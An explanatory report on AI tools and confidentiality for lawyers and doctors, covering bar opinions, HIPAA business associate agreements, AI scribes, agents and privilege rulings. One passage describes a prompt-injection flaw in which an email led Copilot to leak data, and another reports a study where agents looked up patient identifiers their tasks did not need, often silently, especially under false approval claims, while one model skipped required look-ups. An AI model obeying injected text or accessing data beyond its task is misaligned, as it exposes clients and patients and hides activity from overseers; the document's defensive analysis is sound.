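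Survey evidence suggests that some legal professionals use AI tools their firms have not adopted. AffiniPay, which sells software to law firms, surveyed more than 2,800 legal professionals for its 2025 industry report. Of these, 31% used generative AI for work, while 21% said their firm had adopted it. The company, now called 8am, put individual use at 69% in its 2026 report, which was based on more than 1,300 responses. The gap in the first survey does not prove that anyone broke a rule, since a small firm may let its lawyers use a tool without formally adopting it. The respondents may also be more interested in technology than most lawyers, and neither usage figure shows how many people entered client information. Still, a managing partner should not assume that staff use only the tools the firm has bought.

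California's bar says that junior lawyers must exercise their own judgment, and must not use AI in a way that breaches their duties even if a supervisor tells them to. If a partner tells an associate to paste the whistleblower's interview notes into a consumer chatbot, the associate should refuse. However, Model Rule 5.2 protects a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable decision on an arguable question.

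### Whether lawyers can supervise software

The ABA extended Rule 5.3 beyond human assistants in 2012, when it changed the title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance" and added a comment on services outside the firm, such as online storage of client information. Lawyers who use such a service must make reasonable efforts to ensure that it operates in a way compatible with their own duties, which for an AI tool largely means vetting the provider.

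It is less clear whether the rule applies to the software itself. According to CLEAR's *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*, one question for the Florida Bar's 2024 opinion on generative AI was whether lawyers must supervise AI under the standard for non-lawyer assistants. Florida's rule defines an assistant as a person, but the bar concluded that the same standards were a useful guide. It warned that lawyers who rely on AI "risk many of the same perils" as those who relied on inexperienced assistants.

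In a footnote to its 2026 guidance, California's bar says that the duty of competence requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents". The bar adds in the same footnote that it uses "supervise" in the ordinary sense unless it is referring specifically to the supervision rules. Guideline 9D of New York's state guidelines places automated systems alongside staff and vendors.

California's approach seems cleaner, because the supervision rules assume someone who can understand an instruction and be held to it. A paralegal who sends a file to the wrong address will probably remember the reprimand and can explain what went wrong. An AI model normally carries a correction into later conversations only if the tool has a memory feature, its explanation of a mistake may be wrong, and nobody can discipline it. Gellis suggests that a truly autonomous AI might someday take the bar exam and answer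 to clients as lawyers do, but until then the lawyer remains accountable.

A firm can limit an AI tool's access more easily than a person's. A paralegal with a key to the file room can open any cabinet, but the firm can give an AI tool access to one client's folder and no others. For confidentiality, limiting access matters more than checking the tool's work. If a lawyer uploads a whistleblower's notes to be summarised, the notes will still be in the provider's log even if the summary is perfect. The lawyer has to supervise the choice of document and account before the upload, because proofreading afterwards will not get the text back.

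### Tools that listen

AI notetakers join a video call or run on a phone, convert the speech to text, label the speakers and use a language model to summarise the conversation. They pose a particular problem for confidentiality because nobody chooses what information they receive. A lawyer can leave the client's name out of a prompt, but a notetaker captures whatever anyone says, including a remark about the client's health made before the meeting starts.

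The recording can also reach people who should not have it. In 2024 an engineer, Alex Bilzerian, said that the notetaker Otter had emailed him the transcript of a video meeting with investors, including hours of their private conversation after he had left the call. If a law firm used the same settings during a settlement call, the software could send the other side the firm's discussion of the lowest offer its client would accept.

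In December 2025, the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 2025-6 on the use of AI to record, transcribe and summarise client conversations. New York's criminal law allows a person to record a call without telling the others on it, but lawyers in the state may not record a client that way, as the New York State Bar Association explains. The city committee applied the same principle to AI recording. A lawyer must first get the client's informed consent, according to 2Civility, a site on legal professionalism. The lawyer must also check the transcript and summary, protect the stored copies, and train and supervise staff who use the tool, according to *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a summary by the vendor Ezel.

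Older opinions on recording dealt with machines that only preserved what people said. FMG Law's *Ethical Ramifications of Using AI in Attorney Client Conversations* points out that AI tools can also draw inferences from the recording. A client might say that she may have signed the form late, and the tool's summary might record that she admitted signing it late. If the lawyer does not correct the summary, the mistake stays in the file, possibly for years.

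Even with consent, recording may be a bad idea. 2Civility warns that clients who know they are being recorded may hold back details that matter to the case. This is a serious drawback because confidentiality traditionally exists to let clients speak frankly. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026) interprets the opinion to mean that lawyers should also consider whether recording makes tactical sense. A recording can preserve careless remarks that a lawyer's brief handwritten notes would leave out.

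The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2*, issued in August 2026, allows lawyers to use AI to record, transcribe and summarise conversations with witnesses, opponents and other non-clients if they have permission. But the committee cautioned that this may be unwise even when it is allowed, according to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*. A practical difficulty is that the AI notetaker on such a call may belong to the other side. Everything the lawyer says about her client then goes to a provider that her firm has never vetted, and the client's consent to the firm's own tool does not cover this. She can ask the other side to turn the notetaker off, or keep sensitive matters out of the call.

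Other laws may apply to the recording. The Law for Lawyers Today describes a class action, filed in December 2025, under an Illinois statute that requires written notice and consent before anyone collects biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. The claim is that AI transcription collected voiceprints without either. A notetaker that recognises speakers by their voices could therefore need the consent of everyone on the call. Hospitals and clinics use similar recording tools under separate health privacy rules.

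### Tools that act

With an ordinary chatbot, the lawyer chooses each document that leaves the firm. An AI agent can make some of those choices itself, and may have standing access to the firm's email and files. Robert reports that the proposed Florida opinion on agents gives the example of an agent with broad access that manages a lawyer's calendar. That agent could assign other agents to review the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and draft agendas.

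Each step can breach confidentiality. The emails concern all the lawyer's clients, most of whom are not involved in next Tuesday's meeting. Anyone who sees an invitation headed "Smith divorce" learns that Smith has consulted a lawyer about a divorce. An agenda drafted from the wrong email thread could disclose one client's information to another.

California's bar requires lawyers to limit what an AI agent can access, and they must not let it send client information outside the firm on its own without appropriate safeguards and human review. Read literally, that requirement covers calendar invitations that contain client details, and reviewing each one would remove much of the time the agent saves. A firm could reduce the burden by having the agent send standard invitations with no client details and letting it draft, but not send, other messages. The bar is stricter about courts, and prohibits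 agents from filing documents or communicating with a court autonomously.

An outsider may also be able to give the agent instructions. An AI model processes both its user's request and the contents of an email as text, and it can mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending one carefully worded email, without anyone clicking on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customer had been affected. Opposing lawyers email a law firm every day, so it is dangerous for one agent to be able to read incoming mail, search client files and send messages. Removing one of these abilities is more reliable than training the agent to ignore every malicious instruction.

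Human review helps only if the reviewer reads the messages. A lawyer who has to approve 80 of them a day will probably start approving them unread. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that lawyers must control what an agent "is allowed to do" as well as check what it wrote. California's bar similarly says that greater autonomy requires more oversight. That seems right, but it also means that the agents expected to save the most time need the most supervision, and some may not be worth using on confidential work.

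The New York State Bar Association has a separate guideline for AI agents, 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". It is grouped with the guidelines on supervising people and vendors, although agents also raise confidentiality questions about access and disclosure. The guideline is about a page long at most, so a firm will have to work out many of the details itself. Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, reports that one of the association's stated aims is to keep legal decisions "in human hands", but an agent that makes no legal decisions can still send the wrong file.

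Under Florida's proposal, clients would be told when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. The bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026. If the committee approves it, the board of governors would probably hold the final vote in spring 2027.

### Discipline and the call for a national framework

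Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* reports that sanctions and professional discipline over AI are increasing. The well-known cases involve invented citations. There appears to be no published American case of a lawyer disciplined for putting client information into an AI tool. The closest case is probably *Munir* in Britain, where the tribunal learned of the upload because the solicitor mentioned it.

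The lack of cases is weak evidence that lawyers are being careful. American disciplinary authorities rely heavily on complaints, and clients have no reason to complain if they never hear that their files were uploaded to an AI tool. A firm that discovers the mistake may be able to delete the conversation and may see no harm to report. A large leak from an AI provider would probably lead to more cases, because clients could then find their files in the leaked data.

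The New York City Bar committee that called for a national framework in August 2026 concluded, according to Law360, that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". Few lawyers would disagree, but this conclusion doesn't help a paralegal decide whether a particular AI account is safe for a client's medical records.

A national rule would help most with agents and recordings, where a firm with offices in several states could otherwise face different requirements for the same tool. But it would be slow to take effect because each state would have to adopt it, and Comment 8 took about a decade to reach 40 states. State bars can revise their guidance much faster. California replaced its 2023 guidance in 2026, which was clearly necessary because lawyers had barely begun to use agents when its committee wrote the first version.

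## Medical confidentiality and AI vendors

Lawyers mostly judge for themselves whether a technology company is safe enough for client information, but American doctors have less choice. Under HIPAA, a hospital must have a written contract with an AI provider before sending it patient records, and federal regulations set most of the contract's terms. The medical profession's ethical codes are older and much looser, though they still matter where HIPAA does not apply or where it allows something that patients would object to.

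### What the medical codes require

Under *3.2.1 Confidentiality* (2022), an opinion in the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics, doctors should disclose only the minimum necessary information and tell the patient when feasible. They should get the patient's specific consent before disclosing information, except when they share it with "other health care personnel" for treatment or health care operations, when the law requires disclosure, or when there is a serious threat of harm.

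Read together with the opinion above, the AMA's *3.3.2 Confidentiality & Electronic Medical Records* (2022) probably allows a doctor to use a well-chosen AI vendor without asking each patient for consent. It assumes that doctors will store records through contracts with service providers, and does not mention consent. The doctor must choose a system that meets acceptable industry standards for access, auditing, security and the disposal of records, and must explain these protections if the patient asks. A strict reader of the opinion above might still conclude that a doctor needs consent every time she pastes notes into a chatbot, because an AI provider's staff are not health care personnel in the ordinary sense.

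The standard used to sound stricter. An earlier opinion on computers, reprinted by the AMA (2011), called for "the utmost effort and care" and addressed its guidelines to computer service organisations as well as doctors. The current standard of "acceptable industry practices" is easier to meet, especially in an industry as new as AI.

Two opinions in the AMA's *Opinions on Privacy, Confidentiality & Medical Records* (2016) apply well to AI, though they were written for other purposes. The first concerns outsiders who want to observe a consultation. The patient must explicitly agree, the observer must accept medical standards of confidentiality, and the doctor may never take payment for allowing it. Company employees giving technical assistance do not count as outside observers. Software that only drafts the doctor's notes resembles these employees, but if its maker also keeps the recording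 to improve the product, the maker is closer to an outside observer.

The second opinion concerns companies that collect data from medical records for marketing. Under it, doctors should give these companies only de-identified data and tell each patient what the data is for. The AMA had drug companies in mind, but the opinion is the code's closest equivalent to a rule on training AI models.

The AMA's AI policy mostly sets out what the association will lobby for. In its November 2024 report, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the association called for collecting as little data as possible and giving patients clear ways to grant, refuse or withdraw consent. It also complained that new federal transparency rules did not hold AI developers accountable for privacy.

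The association was less specific in June 2026, when its delegates considered a resolution from Indiana on AI scribes, which record consultations and draft the notes. The draft resolution (AMA, 2026) called for federal regulation that would require informed consent, an opt-in for secondary use, data minimisation and accountability for vendors. According to ISMA, the Indiana state medical association, the delegates adopted only a call for federal regulation "that protects clinician and patient privacy", without any of the four specific requirements.

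Delegates at the same meeting "highly recommended" training before anyone uses AI in the medical record (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). They also wanted the law to require that autonomous tools work at the direction of the treating physician. In October the association published a governance framework for AI agents (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*).

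The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, revised its International Code of Medical Ethics in 2022. The code allows doctors to disclose information without consent only in exceptional cases, and they must then limit the information, the recipients and the duration of the disclosure. The limits on recipients and duration are useful for thinking about AI vendors, because a prompt can pass through several companies and each can keep it for a different time. The association's Declaration of Taipei covers databases of health information used for purposes beyond the patient's own care. A company that trains a model on medical records is using them in a very similar way. The declaration generally requires consent, and patients should be told about any commercial use.

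In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, lets them rely on implied consent when they share information for a patient's own care. The patient must be able to find out easily what happens to the information and must not have objected, and the recipient must understand that it is confidential. The GMC does not expect doctors to assess the security of large computer systems that the NHS provides unless they help to commission or manage them, but American solo lawyers have no similar exemption.

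The case of the Royal Free hospital trust in London shows that implied consent has limits. From 2015 the trust gave Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The trust argued that this was part of the patients' direct care. In 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because patients would not have expected this use of their records.

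Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must get permission before recording a client's voice and warn clients about the privacy risks of electronic services. The association's 2025 AI guidance makes the use of AI tools part of informed consent. Illinois went further in August 2025, with a law that requires therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI in connection with a recorded or transcribed session.

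### HIPAA's chain of contracts

HIPAA binds health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and doctors and hospitals that bill electronically. It protects identifiable health information, called protected health information (PHI). A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on a hospital's behalf is a business associate, whether or not it has signed anything. An AI provider that shortens a discharge summary for a hospital therefore becomes a business associate when it receives the text. If the hospital has no business associate agreement (BAA) with the provider, it has broken the law even if the provider deletes the text immediately.

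The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has fined organisations for sharing patient information without a business associate agreement (BAA). In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 after giving a company the X-rays and other information of 17,300 patients without one. The company was going to transfer the images to electronic form and keep the silver from the film.

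A BAA must:

- state what the vendor may do with the PHI, and forbid everything else unless the law requires it
- require the vendor to follow HIPAA's Security Rule, and to report breaches and unauthorised uses
- bind the vendor's subcontractors to the same restrictions
- help patients to see and correct their records
- open the vendor's relevant records to HHS
- require the vendor to return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible
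- let the hospital end the contract if the vendor seriously breaches it

Much of this resembles the vendor checklist in the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, but a hospital, unlike a lawyer, cannot decide that a particular term is unnecessary. The subcontractor rule also fixes a weakness in the lawyers' checklist. If a hospital buys an AI scribe from a small company that uses OpenAI's model, the hospital needs a BAA with the small company, which needs one with OpenAI. Since 2013 HHS has also been able to fine business associates directly, so the vendor answers to a regulator as well as to its customer.

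Encryption does not remove the need for a contract. In 2016 HHS stated in guidance that a cloud company holding only encrypted PHI, without the key, is still a business associate, because encryption does not stop data from being corrupted or becoming unavailable in an emergency. The only exception is for "conduits" that just pass data along, such as the post office or an internet carrier. A hospital that stores its AI logs with a cloud company therefore needs a BAA with that company, even if only the hospital holds the encryption keys.

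HIPAA places less of a duty on hospitals to check whether a vendor keeps its promises. HHS has said that hospitals need not actively monitor their business associates, though they must act if they learn of a serious violation. In January 2025, however, it proposed a large revision of the Security Rule that would require hospitals to obtain written verification every year that each business associate has the required technical safeguards. Encryption and multi-factor authentication would become compulsory, with few exceptions. HHS also stated in the proposal that the Security Rule protects PHI in AI training data.

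Annual verification would bring medicine closer to the lawyers' approach. HHS estimated that the proposed changes would cost about $9 billion in the first year, and hospital groups asked the department to withdraw them, so a hospital should check where the proposal stands before signing a long contract.

### How much the vendor may receive

Even with a business associate agreement, a hospital must limit the protected health information it uses, requests or discloses to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The American Medical Association added the same limit to its ethics code in 2016 and noted that it was following HIPAA.

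The main exception allows doctors to share information freely with one another for treatment. A family doctor can send a surgeon the whole file without checking which pages are relevant. An AI company is not a health care provider, so as the rule is worded, this exception does not cover what a doctor sends it, even if she is using the tool to treat the patient. If she uses the tool to draft a referral letter about a patient's knee, she should paste in the notes about the knee and leave out the ones about the patient's divorce.

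De-identified information is no longer PHI, so a doctor can send it to a vendor without a BAA. HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification. In the first, an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. In the second, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, nearly all dates more precise than a year, and most places smaller than a state. The second method also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.

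The second method works well for a table of laboratory results but is harder to apply to free text. A note that describes the patient as the first woman to command the local fire brigade can identify her even without names or dates, and software that searches for names and dates would miss it. Deleting only the patient's name from the notes, as a busy doctor might, is far from sufficient.

### Whether a vendor may train on patient data

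A vendor acting as a hospital's business associate may use protected health information (PHI) only as its business associate agreement allows, and generally only in ways that would be lawful for the hospital itself. Because hospitals may use PHI to improve their own services, the vendor can probably use a hospital's records to adjust a tool for that hospital, if the agreement permits it. Using the records to train a general model for sale to other customers is much harder to justify, because the vendor does that for its own benefit.

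Some vendors could point to an exception that allows a business associate to use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". The phrase most naturally covers keeping accounts, getting legal advice and similar tasks. If it also covered product development, the limits on the vendor's use of PHI would mean little. A hospital should not rely on this reading, and can use the BAA to prohibit training on PHI.

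The more common route is de-identification. HHS treats removing the identifiers as a use of PHI, so the vendor may do it only if the BAA gives permission. Once the data is properly de-identified, HIPAA no longer restricts it, and the vendor can train on it, sell it or keep it forever without telling the patients. A short clause permitting the vendor to "de-identify data" may therefore be the most important sentence in the contract, though a hospital administrator could easily mistake it for a privacy protection.

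On this point, the ethics code is stricter than the law. If the AMA's opinion on data collection companies applies, doctors should tell each patient the commercial purpose for which their data will be used, even when it is de-identified. Few hospitals could do that for millions of records, which may be a reason to refuse the clause.

Patients who object after their records have been shared have little recourse. HIPAA gives them no right to sue. In 2019 a former patient of the University of Chicago's medical centre sued on other grounds after the centre shared records with Google for research on predicting medical outcomes. The records had no names but included dates and free-text notes. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2023 because the patient could not show a concrete harm.

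### What a signed agreement leaves out

Providers sell "HIPAA-ready" services, but a business associate agreement (BAA) typically covers only particular features and settings. OpenAI's, for example, excludes web search with live internet access. If a doctor asks about a rare side effect in a 43-year-old pilot with a transplanted kidney, the model may put some of those details into a search, sending them to companies that have no contract with the hospital.

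The BAA can cover an offline version of the search, which uses only stored pages, if the hospital has zero data retention and uses the right access key. However, the older "preview" version of the search tool ignores the offline setting and behaves as if live access were on, so a developer could choose the correct setting, see no error message and still send PHI outside the agreement.

A provider that has signed a BAA may still keep customer data. OpenAI can move a healthcare customer from zero data retention to one of its two retention arrangements, and the customer may continue to process PHI even though OpenAI then stores it. Under Safety Retention, a psychiatrist's notes on a patient who fantasises about poisoning his colleagues would be obvious candidates for review by OpenAI's staff. HIPAA allows a business associate's employees to see PHI when the agreement permits it, but the patient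 would probably be astonished to learn that OpenAI's staff could read the notes.

Only three of the 28 services on OpenAI's list are eligible for these two arrangements, and audio transcription is not one of them. A hospital that has built a scribe on that service should therefore ask OpenAI before a move what would happen to the scribe.

Anthropic similarly restricts its newest models. Customers with a BAA can use its Covered Models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, only in certain configurations, which Anthropic lists separately. A BAA that a hospital signed before these models existed may not cover every model and feature now on offer. The hospital therefore has to check each new one against the agreement, much as a lawyer has to keep rereading a provider's terms.

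### Chatbots that patients use themselves

Whether HIPAA protects a blood test result depends on which organisation holds it. If a hospital offers a chatbot through its patient website, the chatbot's maker is a business associate. If the patient downloads the result and uploads it to her own ChatGPT account, OpenAI is acting for her and HIPAA does not apply. This is true even of products designed for medical questions, such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which can connect to a user's medical records.

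Other laws cover part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and it requires many health apps to notify users of breaches. In 2023 it made the online therapy company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Washington State requires companies outside HIPAA to get consent for many uses of health data. But these laws mostly hold companies to their own promises or to what users agreed to by clicking. A doctor who suggests that a patient "ask ChatGPT" about a diagnosis should perhaps mention that the conversation will not be confidential as the consultation was.

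### AI scribes

AI scribes work much like the notetakers that lawyers use, but they draft a medical note that covers the patient's account, the findings and the plan. The doctor corrects the note, signs it and adds it to the medical record.

An ordinary medical visit used to leave one note. With an AI scribe, it can leave a recording, a transcript, a draft and the signed note. The first three can contain things a doctor would not have written down, such as a remark about a sister's drinking. Deleting them promptly protects the patient, but also removes the best evidence if somebody later disputes the note.

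Doctors like AI scribes because they hate paperwork. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on each note by about 9.5% compared with the control group, while Microsoft's scribe made no significant difference. Some users in other studies report feeling less exhausted, which may matter more than the minutes saved. These benefits are real, but they are not large enough to justify using a scribe without asking the patient.

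Patients' willingness to consent depends on what they are told. Lawrence and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients during a trial of AI scribes at NYU Langone Health in New York. About 82% said they would consent after a basic explanation, but this fell to 55% when the explanation included details of the AI, data storage and the companies involved. The sample was small and came from one health system, and patients may act differently in front of their doctor than they say they would in a survey. Still, a drop of that size suggests that many patients who agree when told "I use an app to take notes" have not really agreed to how the app works or what happens to their data.

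HIPAA lets a hospital share protected health information with a business associate, such as an AI scribe vendor, for treatment and operations without the patient's consent. State recording laws may still require consent. In California, everyone in a confidential conversation must consent to its recording, so a hospital that records patients without their consent can break state law even if its business associate agreement with the vendor fully complies with HIPAA.

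In November 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. He alleges that Sharp used an AI scribe made by Abridge to record his appointment that July without his knowledge. He says he found out from his medical notes, which stated that he had consented. His lawyers estimate that Sharp recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so the theoretical total is about $500 million, though courts rarely award such sums in full.

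These are allegations, and Sharp may have a good answer to them. Either way, the detail about the notes is a warning to other hospitals. A template that adds "patient consented to recording" to every note creates a false medical record whenever the doctor forgets to ask. Doctors should have to enter the consent themselves.

No American professional rule is as detailed as the New York City Bar's opinion on recording clients. A proposal published by the AMA (2025) would have required informed consent before any recording with wearable devices and banned their covert use in care. The broad resolution on scribes that delegates adopted in 2026 is less strict.

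NHS England issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. Before using one, an NHS organisation must assess its effect on data protection and prepare a clinical safety case. A tool that summarises the conversation will probably also count as a medical device, which its maker must register, while one that only transcribes may not. That June a senior NHS official warned hospitals and practices that many were using products that did not meet these requirements. In January 2026 NHS England published a register of suppliers. It resembles the list of vetted tools that small American law firms would like from their bar associations, except that the suppliers certify their own compliance.

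NHS England's requirements apply mainly to the organisation and leave the conversation with the patient to the doctor. In about fifteen seconds, she could explain that she would like to use software that records the visit and drafts her notes, that an outside company processes the recording and deletes it after a stated number of days, and that the patient can say no. The clinic must be able to manage appointments without the software so that patients have a real option to refuse.

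AI scribes need more care in therapy. HIPAA gives special protection to psychotherapy notes, a therapist's own analysis of a session, but only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record. A scribe that automatically files its summary in the general record would let many more people read that material, and the special protection would not apply.

### Agents that read more than they need

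A scribe receives whatever people say in the room, but an AI agent connected to a hospital's records can decide what to look up, which makes the minimum necessary rule much harder to apply. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested whether agents look up patients' identities when they have no reason to.

The researchers created 100 synthetic patients and gave each one traceable fake identifiers, such as a name and social security number. An agent had separate tools for retrieving clinical information, laboratory results and identifiers. The identifier tool's description included an instruction to use it only when a task explicitly required that kind of information. Four of the nine tasks, such as finding a patient's insurance number, required it, while the other five, such as assessing kidney function, did not.

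The researchers varied the system's privacy instructions and the wording of the request. Some requests were plain, while others included a claim of urgency, an instruction to ignore the privacy rules or a statement that someone had already approved every look-up. They ran 374,000 trials across five models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro looked up identifiers in 24.4% of trials where the task did not need them, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%, even excluding a condition that told agents to gather everything. Manipulative requests greatly raised these averages. The rate was between 0.3% and 1.3% with a plain request, but between 43% and 76% with a false claim of approval. A hurried employee could easily write such a claim without meaning harm.

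Strict instructions reduced unnecessary look-ups, but even under the strictest policy the three models made them in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In roughly half to nine-tenths of those cases, depending on the model, the identifiers did not appear in the final answer, which Lee and colleagues call silent access. A supervisor who read only the answers would not have noticed these look-ups. The extra information did not clearly make the answers more complete.

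Two models did much better. GPT-5.5 made no unnecessary look-ups when instructed to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 made none in any condition, but under one set of instructions it failed to make 15.4% of the look-ups its task required. Missing a required look-up, such as a patient's phone number, can also cause harm in a hospital.

The researchers then tested a gate, a second check that approves or blocks each look-up before it happens, on look-ups proposed by DeepSeek V4 Pro. Silent access fell from 3.72% of trials to almost zero, and Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the gate, wrongly blocked only 0.6% of the necessary look-ups. This is probably a best case, because the gate was given the same rule that the researchers had used to label the tasks. A simple rule that blocked the identifier tool for whole types of task worked just as well, so a hospital that knows what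 an agent is for can leave that tool out.

The experiment was simpler than hospital practice, where doctors' notes mix identifiers with clinical facts, so no separate tool could hold all the names. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also ran only once each, with different settings from the other models, and their developers have both since released newer models.

Silent access is not necessarily illegal. Hospitals apply the minimum necessary rule mainly by role, so a ward nurse may open the records she needs for her work without anyone reviewing each look-up. Lee and colleagues accept this, and present a check on every look-up as a stricter rule that a hospital could choose to adopt. There is a good reason to adopt it for agents that run on a vendor's model, because any unnecessary access by such an agent is also an unnecessary disclosure to the vendor. A social security number that a nurse glances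 at stays in the hospital, but one that a hosted agent retrieves goes to the vendor, even if no human at the hospital ever sees it.

The hospital's own access logs are the best place to look for this, if they show which agent made each request and for what task.

Earlier research found models even less reliable when users asked for something improper. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, gave 15 models 81 requests that would breach HIPAA or the GDPR if fulfilled. On average the models failed 86% of the time, and 67% of the time when told to follow both laws. The researchers designed the requests to elicit violations, so these figures do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, and the models are now old. But the instruction's modest effect is consistent with the newer study. Telling a model to comply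 with HIPAA is a weak safeguard compared with not giving it the data.

### Fixed terms and case-by-case judgement

The two American professions started from much the same duty of secrecy and arrived at different ways of handling vendors.

| | Lawyers under the ABA's rules | Doctors and hospitals under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the vendor | Advised, with terms left to the lawyer's judgement | Compulsory, with required terms |
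| Checking the vendor | A reasonable investigation | Written assurances, unless the 2025 proposal takes effect |
| Vendor's liability | Under its contract | Under its contract and directly to HHS |
| Consent to the vendor | Needed for self-learning tools | Not needed if there is a BAA |
| Sensitivity of the information | Central to what is reasonable | Rarely changes the contract |

The medical approach is easier for a small practice to follow. If a vendor will not sign a business associate agreement, a family doctor cannot use it for protected health information. She does not have to estimate the chance of a leak or decide whether a liability cap is acceptable. Because every American hospital must ask for the same basic terms, large vendors have had to offer them.

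The weakness is that people can rely on a signed form instead of thinking about the risk. HIPAA requires essentially the same contract for a record of a flu jab as for one of an abortion or a psychiatric admission, though the harm from a leak is very different. A doctor who applied the lawyers' factors would treat these records differently, perhaps by using the hosted tool for the first and writing up the others herself. Her ethics code also supports this, since it calls for protecting trust and not merely having the right paperwork.

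Compulsory contracts do not prevent disasters either. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processed payments and claims for a large part of American medicine. The AMA describes the disruption to thousands of practices, and the company later put the number of people affected at about 190 million. Its customers had contracts of the kind HIPAA requires. The attackers got in through a system without multi-factor authentication, a weakness that an inspection might reveal but a signed contract does not.

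Lawyers could adopt the compulsory terms of HIPAA's business associate agreements, particularly the rule that binds every subcontractor. Lawyers' habit of asking whether a particular document should go to a vendor at all would also be useful to doctors. For example, a psychiatrist treating a well-known local judge should probably write that note by hand, even if she has a valid agreement that satisfies HIPAA's contract rule.

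## When using an AI tool gives up legal privilege

Lawyers and doctors can breach a duty of confidentiality as soon as they upload a file, but privilege usually matters months or years later, when an opponent demands a document and a judge decides whether its owner may withhold it. In 2026 several American judges ruled on whether AI conversations were protected, mostly after a client, or someone with no lawyer, had typed a legal problem into a consumer chatbot. The rulings conflict, partly because attorney-client privilege and work product protection have different requirements and people lose them in different ways.

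### What each protection requires

Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts. A client who told her lawyer that she signed a form late can refuse to reveal what she told him, but she has to answer if the other side asks her under oath when she signed. An opponent can't overcome the privilege by showing a strong need for the evidence.

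In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protects work product, meaning documents and other tangible things that a party or its representative prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. They need not be communications with a lawyer, so an investigator's photographs can qualify. But the protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege, because an opponent can get the material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. The usual example is a statement from a witness who has since died. Judges give much stronger protection to a lawyer's own opinions and theories, known as opinion work product.

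A client can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing a privileged conversation with almost any outsider, because the privilege exists to keep conversations between client and lawyer private. Work product protection exists to stop one side from using the other's preparation, so a party usually loses it only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. A client who forwards her lawyer's letter to her brother has probably lost the privilege, but if she sends him her own notes for the trial, they are probably still work product.

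A judge ruling on attorney-client privilege has to decide whether an AI provider counts as an outsider. Sharing material with an outside provider doesn't harm a claim to work product protection unless the material is likely to reach the other side through that provider.

### United States v. Heppner

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his defence strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make. He already had lawyers, but they had not suggested this. When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording the conversations.

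Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege for three reasons: he had typed in things he learned from them, he had made the documents to get their advice, and he had later shared the contents with them. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge decided. They filed their motion on 6 February 2026, and Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* notes that Heppner filed no response before the hearing four days later. Judge Jed Rakoff therefore had written argument only from the prosecutors when he ruled against Heppner at that hearing. He gave written reasons on 17 February in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, and thought the ruling was the first of its kind in the country.

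Rakoff's first reason for rejecting the privilege claim was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he said was enough on its own. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using a word processor than talking to someone. He replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship.

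His second ground was that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and answers, use them to train Claude, and disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". It could disclose personal data in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited an order from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which another judge found that users had no substantial privacy interest in their logged conversations.

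The policy version Rakoff cited dates from February 2025, but Anthropic did not switch its consumer default to training until that September. The opinion doesn't give Heppner's settings or the exact dates of his conversations, so Anthropic may never have trained on them. Rakoff relied on what the policy permitted, so his reasoning did not depend on what Anthropic had actually done.

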